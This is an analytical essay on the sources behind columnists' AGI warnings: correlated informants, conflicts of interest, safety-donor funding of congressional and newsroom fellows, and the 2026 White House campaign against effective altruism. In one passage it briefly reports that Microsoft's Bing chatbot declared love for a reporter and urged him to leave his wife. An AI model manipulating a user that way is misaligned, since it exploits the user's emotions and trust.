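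Nobody has measured ρ for Klein's informants, and 0.5 is only an example. Measuring it would take a long record of each person's forecasts and their outcomes. The correlation might be fairly low, because staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google see different unreleased models and have reason to doubt their rivals' boasts. Agreement among the informants wouldn't by itself show that ρ is high, since ρ describes their errors and people can agree because they are all right, as when ten astronomers predict the same eclipse.

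The formula also understates the error, because it assumes that errors would cancel out if enough people were asked. If lab employees tend to expect AGI three years too soon, perhaps because optimists are more likely to apply for the job, the average forecast of a thousand of them will still be three years too soon.

Policymakers who follow a columnist can mistake repeated warnings from the same people for independent ones, just as the columnist can with his sources. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, and many came from the technology industry. Amodei testified in July 2023, then talked to Klein in 2024 and Douthat in 2026. Toner testified at the last of the hearings and later talked to Klein. A senator who attended the hearings and listened to both podcasts might think that each warning came from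 a different person, when some came from the same one.

### Sources with something to gain

Claims that AGI is near can help a lab raise money, but calls for caution may also serve its interests. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that the labs' finances could be the real reason their leaders asked for a slowdown that September. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money very fast. Amodei proposed letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace, which Wimbish and Dayen see as the beginnings of a cartel. They also read his remark that the government and the public "need to have a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

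The critics have a point about coordination, since companies that agree to slow down together also protect each other from competition. But critics had previously accused the labs of hyping AGI to attract investors, and now accused them of wanting to slow down because of their costs. Both accusations could be true at different times. But if critics can find a self-interested motive for both speeding up and slowing down, finding one gives a columnist little evidence about whether the warning is correct.

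Some of the sources also acted against their interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. (OpenAI later said it would not take former employees' shares away.) His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, because people who have worked together can share a mistake just as easily when they are sincere.

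Anthropic's prominence among the guests is harder to excuse, because the company has its own view of what regulation should look like. Its founders gave three of the four interviews with lab staff. Barakat found that the Times's reporting tended to cast some actors as heroes and others as villains, including in stories that set Anthropic against OpenAI. If policymakers mostly hear the case for caution from Anthropic, they may mistake the company's preferences for those of safety researchers in general, some of whom think Anthropic should not be building its models at all.

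### Access

A journalist who depends on interviews with chief executives might go easy on them. Roose and Newton had a lot of this kind of access at *Hard Fork*.

There is little sign, though, that tough coverage cost them interviews. In February 2023 Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The conversation embarrassed both companies, and that December the Times sued them for copyright infringement. Altman still appeared at a live recording of *Hard Fork* in June 2025, where he brought up the lawsuit almost immediately. A chief executive who wants to reach the public and Washington needs the Times too. A journalist at a smaller outlet, or one without a famous podcast, might lose access over similar coverage.

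Access can also influence coverage in ways that no lawsuit would reveal. A host may drop a question he expects to go badly, or come to like people he sees often. These effects would not appear in a transcript, so it is hard to show that they happened or that they didn't.

However, insiders sometimes admit things that their companies would never announce. Klein told Buchanan that he had talked to people at the labs about the danger of foreign spies stealing their models. He said they knew it was a problem but found it "really annoying to work in a truly secure way". Policymakers ought to know that, but Klein did not say which labs he meant, so none had to respond, and a congressional committee would not have known whom to summon.

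### Missing perspectives

Klein and Douthat's guests said a lot about what AI might do in a few years and much less about what it was already doing to people who had no say in it, such as tenants or job applicants turned down by software. The two subjects call for different laws. A policymaker who has heard only about AGI is more likely to think of chip exports and model testing than of rules against automated discrimination.

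Klein has tried to make up for some of this himself. In an episode of The Last Invention, a podcast about the history of AI, he argued that the problem of aligning AI with human interests is "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations". Many critics of the labs would agree. But one sentence from Klein is different from an hour-long interview in which a critic makes the argument and answers his objections.

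A fair reply is that safety researchers' own perspective was missing from most of the news. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these into six categories. Risks to society came first, followed by legal risks, harmful content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers used different categories for six countries and again found social and economic risks near the top, although right-wing American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI.

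These studies probably undercount the Times, because the researchers could not collect most articles behind paywalls. They still suggest that a columnist who interviewed Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo offered something most readers did not get elsewhere. Columnists have no duty to represent every view, and nobody would learn much from a podcast that tried to. This defence is weaker when the people left out are those who doubt that AGI is near. Their objection bears directly on the forecast that Klein endorsed, and he apparently interviewed none of them between January 2023 and October 2026.

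### Former officials and the labs

No lab was paying Buchanan, but he explained on the podcast why a government official might still have to rely on the labs. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight, microprocessors and the internet, so it understood those technologies firsthand. The government had not funded modern AI in the same way, he said, so by default it lacked that understanding.

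An official in that position learns about new models largely from the companies that make them. If he repeats what he learned to a columnist, the columnist hears the labs' opinion from someone who does not work for a lab, and may count this as confirmation, as reporters did over Iraq. People also move between government and the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards.

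But Buchanan also had other evidence. The AI Safety Institute had tested some models itself. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition to test how well AI could find and fix software flaws, and Buchanan mentioned it on the podcast. He may also have seen intelligence on Chinese progress. His view was therefore partly independent of the labs, though listeners couldn't judge how much. Klein could have asked which trend lines came from the government's own tests, and the answer might have been the most useful part of the episode.

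### Personal ties

Klein is friends with some of the people who worry most about AI. Piper, his guest in March 2023, had been his colleague at Vox. Douthat is a friend of Vance's. These connections are public, but listeners who don't already know about them would have to look them up.

*Hard Fork*'s hosts have been more open about their ties. When AI companies came up, Roose would remind listeners that he worked for the Times, which was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and Newton would add that his partner worked at Anthropic. They did this so often that it became a running joke. Newton's tie is much closer than most that worry press critics, because his household has a financial interest in a company he covers. A newspaper might have taken a reporter in his position off the subject.

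Disclosure helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more than advisers who kept it secret, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than when the advisers kept the incentive secret. Journalists have reputations to protect, unlike strangers in a laboratory, so the effect on them may well be smaller.

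People also tend to leave out a disclosure when they pass on an opinion. A Senate aide who hears Newton's opinion of Anthropic from a short clip or a colleague probably won't hear about his partner.

### The case against AGI talk, and the columnists' defence

The AI Now Institute has a more basic objection than any of these, which is that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could solve every problem seems to justify any sacrifice. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people were not going to solve climate change anyway and AI might. Belief in AGI also protects the largest companies. If AGI requires ever more data and computing power, only the few firms that already have them can build it, and investors must keep paying. According to the institute,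 people who warn of extinction unintentionally help these companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are.

It compares the present with the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general progress in AI. Worry about a foreign rival, Japan, drove that programme too, and it failed even by its own standards.

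Much of this concerns who benefits from the forecast, but a forecast can be correct even if people profit from it. The institute's more direct evidence is a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in the same month as the Buchanan interview. Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

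This seriously undercuts Klein's claim to listeners that "virtually everybody who works in this area" was trying to warn them of what was coming. He was describing the people who called him, and most of the field seems to have disagreed with them about how far existing methods could go. The survey question did not quite match his claim, since AGI could arrive soon through new methods, and the labs were already adding some. Many respondents also had no access to the labs' newest models. But a columnist who had called ten of them at random would have gotten a very different impression.

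The best defence of Klein and Douthat begins with that difference in access. In early 2025 few people had used the models that the labs would release later that year, and almost all of those people worked for the labs or had close ties to them. A columnist who refused to listen to interested parties would have ignored the people with the most recent evidence, and readers would have been worse off if Klein had kept quiet about so many calls.

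The columnists also disclosed a good deal. Klein explained how the Buchanan interview came about, and the Times published a transcript that Marcus, Lee and anyone else could criticise. Both columnists pressed their guests, and Douthat made clear that the forecast was Kokotajlo's.

This defence works very well for reporting what insiders believed, but less well for Klein's conclusion that they were right. The two main reasons he gave for that conclusion were the number of people who had told him so and his own impression of a new research tool. He could not have tested the unreleased models, but he could have asked each caller what they had personally seen and told listeners how many separate pieces of evidence there were.

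### The forecast so far

Klein expected systems that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, better than most people can. Two to three years from the interview is March 2027 to March 2028. He also said the systems would arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. As of October 2026, neither deadline has passed.

Progress since the interview has been very fast. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight days before Klein's episode. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. But these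 are mostly software tasks, and Klein's definition covers everything people do on a computer.

AI research still needs people, even though it is the work the labs have tried hardest to automate. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", but a person had to intervene in over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results.

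Forecasters disagree, partly because they use different definitions. In July 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, five months after Klein's three years run out but before Trump leaves office. They expected the first fully general system in October 2032. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), the median expert said 2050. Under that survey's definition, AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than outperforming most people.

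Klein's forecast therefore looks more plausible than it did to many of his critics in March 2025. The fairest test of it is the definition he gave his listeners, which current systems do not yet meet. Even in 2029, people may not agree on whether he was right. The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could pass that test with a very popular product that couldn't do most office jobs.

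## Investigations of funding and organised outreach

Klein's sources could have shared friends, employers and information without anyone planning what they told him. Some of President Trump's allies go further and accuse wealthy donors of organising and paying for the warnings about AI.

The accusation tends not to distinguish between money, coordination and ordinary persuasion. Money means grants, salaries and donations, many of which leave public records. Coordination means agreeing privately on who will say what and when, and proving it usually takes a message or a witness. Ordinary persuasion, such as ringing a journalist or offering an interview, is something anyone with a strong opinion might do, as Buchanan did when he contacted Klein.

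### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.) Politico found that it was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

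The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Schumer's three closest allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow, although Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune, called this covert influence. That is a little strong, since a 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the fellows and Horizon named them on its website. But few people would have looked there, and David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask where the fellows came from.

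The payments and placements are well documented, but the fellows' achievements are mostly inferred. Open Philanthropy advertised that the fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. Politico did not trace any bill provision to a fellow, and the senators' offices said that senators made their own decisions. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it did not require any particular worldview.

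Critics also questioned Open Philanthropy's motives. Some of the researchers it funded wanted the government to license advanced AI, which could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those two companies more than anyone else. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy, and Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing.

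The clearest example of outreach in Politico's report came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Alstott wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the proposal was unfinished, and that its funders do not influence its conclusions. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, also argued for licensing in The Washington Post. Researchers with this kind of support could therefore reach both staffers and newspaper readers without going through a columnist.

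The foundation provided nearly all the funding for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Klein's guests Buchanan and Toner both worked. The center said its research was completely independent, and Klein interviewed Buchanan about his time in the White House, not at Georgetown. Still, listeners judging the guests' independence would have wanted to know about the funding.

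### Fellows in newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters, most of them early in their careers, to cover AI at established news organisations. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the programme had grown from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, with placements at Bloomberg, Time, The Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. Two other funders with ties to effective altruism, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

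The Examiner inferred from the fellows' choice of subjects that the donors were getting the coverage they wanted, but that choice is weak evidence. Many of the Examiner's examples, such as deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' electricity use, are the concerns of critics who think effective altruists worry about the wrong dangers. The Examiner also did not compare the fellows with other reporters covering AI, who may well have picked the same subjects.

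*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes a missing funding disclosure at NBC News. A Tarbell fellow there had revealed that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, though not about the reporting, and NBC added a disclosure. NBC should have included it from the start, but nobody has shown that the institute asked for the story or saw it before publication.

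Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani noted that fellows had written favourable stories about AI and critical ones about OpenAI and Anthropic. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view, at a time when few people trust the media. Semafor, his employer, had briefly hosted a fellow but ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work.

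A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but the donor can still affect how many reporters cover a subject. On its fundraising page, which seeks $6.4 million, the Tarbell Center says it hopes journalists will come to treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change. This is an attempt at agenda-setting, and it could work even if every Tarbell fellow were impartial.

### David Sacks and the billion dollars

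David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saw a much larger operation. In May 2025 he described the people warning about AI as "committed leftists" and "Trump haters", according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*. In October he accused Clark of a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, where he drew on many years of judging companies' claims and said he believed Clark and Amodei meant what they said.

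The following month, Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had counted hundreds of organisations and more than $1 billion from a small group of donors (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Weiss-Blatt's total covers all kinds of work to study or reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including technical research. Sacks treated it as "propaganda money". To show that the propaganda had worked, he cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticise a technology the government is promoting. Better evidence would show American opinion changing where or when the donors spent their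 money.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI has both enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders in both parties agree. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He added that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about extinction.

### The September 2026 memo

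The administration's attacks became more organised after Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026. Within three days, senior figures around Trump were targeting effective altruism, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir and a Trump ally, compared the movement to Marxism, according to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

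A memo about effective altruism then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* and report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for the suffering of shrimp. The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot".

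Most of those ties are real, and Politico had reported several of them three years earlier. The memo's author inferred from them that Amodei's warnings serve the movement's ideology. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without connecting any of them to Amodei. In Curi and Caputo's account, the memo contains no evidence that anyone paid for a particular warning or told Amodei what to say.

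Dario and Daniela Amodei both deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Their denials are hard to assess because the movement has no formal membership and Anthropic has an obvious reason to distance itself from it. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading advocate of effective altruism and works at Anthropic.

The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the effective altruism movement but does not run it. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them sincerely. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he agrees that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but says that global health and development have received much more money for many years. That funding history is a good answer to the claim that the charity work is a front for campaigning about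 AI. It doesn't show how much the movement influences the AI debate, since a modest share of its money could pay for most of a small field.

### Coxon's resignation and the Stanford Review

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 prompted the most detailed claims of coordination. Two days later, *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, pointed out that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from another of Moskovitz's foundations. The article conceded that this did not disprove what he said.

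Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, later obtained an email in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. Two people who knew of the arrangement said the firm was working with him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the firm's clients have included Yudkowsky, but also Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher.

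On the day of the email, a Fox News host asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". He replied, "Not at all." He told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it, but that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) argues that the distinction between help before and after the post does not justify his answer to Fox. If Pirate Wires is right, that seems fair, because the host's question also covered his media appearances.

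Coxon's misleading answer doesn't make his resignation a plot. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile syndicated in the Hindustan Times, reports that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, though it relies on his own account. He left before his Anthropic shares vested. Goertzel (2026) accuses him of media manipulation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, but still thinks his fears are sincere.

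In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for slowing AI down. It said they exploited the Hugging Face attack, then an open letter from 1,300 lab employees, an independent report on the attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay.

The Review found that two nonprofits had helped to organise the letter, and it traced the donors of one and the careers of the other's leaders to effective altruism. It also found that the independent report's writers had worked for groups with similar backers, and it counted 27 members of Congress who reposted Coxon's thread. Its best evidence of coordination is how quickly the first reposts came. Coxon's account had no followers, yet three other accounts, including those of Kokotajlo and a lawyer at one of the nonprofits, reposted the thread within 15 minutes.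 The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so they may have read it and looked him up, but more likely someone had told them to expect the thread.

That suggests a planned announcement, which is normal for someone giving a newspaper an exclusive. It does not show that the same people planned events over two months. The Review produced no message, payment or instruction connecting the letter, the report, the resignation and the essay. It relied on shared funders, old accounts on an effective altruism forum and even former romantic relationships. By that standard the Review would look suspicious too, because Peter Thiel co-founded it, and Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, worked on it as students. The theory also does not easily explain why Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Board members with ties to effective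 altruism had tried and failed to remove Altman, and Musk runs a rival company.

### Whether anything reached a columnist

None of these investigations shows that a newspaper columnist received money or instructions from the AI safety community. The reports by Politico, the Examiner, Semafor and the Stanford Review do not accuse Klein, Douthat, Roose or Friedman of receiving either.

The closest case is The Argument, an online outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025. Its columnists include Matthew Yglesias, who criticised Vance's answers to Douthat. The grant was for journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth", but the Examiner points out that The Argument has also published articles critical of AI companies. The Argument is not a newspaper, and Yglesias was writing about AI before the grant. Casey Newton of *Hard Fork* helps to judge Tarbell's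 grant applications but is not a recipient, according to Creative Writing News.

Grant records would not show ordinary persuasion. Klein interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025, the month after Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. A publicist may well have suggested the interview, as publicists do for most authors with a new book. Investigators would need Klein's emails to find out. Even if they found a pitch, they would still not know why he accepted that one and ignored others.

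### What AI companies and their allies spend

AI companies and their investors also pay to influence politicians and the press. OpenAI has hired experienced political staff from both parties, and Tani describes how the company and its allies have tried to improve the industry's image in the media. Altman gave Klein an interview in 2021. The New Republic reports that the Democratic arm of Leading the Future intervened in 15 primaries. The group's funders include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

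Technology companies and their executives gave much more, over $300 million, to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*. In journalism, OpenAI and Microsoft provided $10 million, half of it in software and credits, for a fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, according to ProPublica, which takes part. Unlike Tarbell, which pays people to report on AI, the programme helps newsrooms use it.

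| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, for AI and biosecurity (2023) | $15.5 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $97 million |
| Open Philanthropy | The Argument | $1 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest newsroom fellowships | $10 million |
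| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Technology companies and executives, including the Brockmans | Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc. | Over $300 million |

The table shows that safety donors and the AI industry differ more in how they spend money than in how much they spend. Safety donors have mainly paid for research, fellowships and reporting, while the industry has put more into elections. The main exception is Anthropic, whose election money goes to the side that favours regulation.

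Safety groups are also learning to campaign more aggressively. Leicht's July 2026 essay *The Flood* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Lori Trahan over a draft AI bill that would have strengthened federal safety rules but overridden many state laws. One advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, expects much more money to arrive when lab employees become rich from selling shares, and warns that spending it through a few visible groups will provoke a backlash.

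### When the messenger becomes the target

The attacks on effective altruism worked best inside the administration. One official told Curi and Caputo that officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Sacks, by then outside the White House, claimed in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would help set up an external evaluation team. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a summary of a Washington Post report, reports that Trump's allies adopted some of the safety advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates aside, and that the allies wanted large consulting firms, not nonprofits, to inspect AI systems. Trump then put Sacks on his new AI task force.

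Effective altruists' politics make them an easy target. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70 percent of them leaned left in a 2024 survey. People often judge a proposal by who supports it. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they believed had backed it, even when its contents went against their usual views.

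The public became more worried about AI during the campaign against the people warning about it. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even after his questions mentioned the risk from China. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of the 39 issues he asked about. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, but that his own side had won over the public.

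Carson has an interest in saying so, but the polls support him. They don't show that the attacks backfired, because the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation were alarming people at the same time. Worry might have grown even faster without the attacks. To separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of those events, a researcher would have to give people the same warning from different messengers.

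Nate Soares told a reporter that he had arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six ended up coming in with questions. Mowshowitz thinks Democrats have been especially keen to catch up. But Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who remains an ally, also wants the government to regulate AI, a view that need not come from effective altruists or The New York Times. He blames the government's failure to regulate on officials who are too close to technology companies.

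The officials' attacks focused on Amodei and effective altruism, and columnists do not seem to have been a major target. Klein's name could still put off Republicans, which is why the editor at The American Conservative called agreeing with him embarrassing. Douthat may be harder to dismiss, because Sacks described the people warning about AI as leftists who hate Trump, and Douthat is a conservative and a friend of Vance's.
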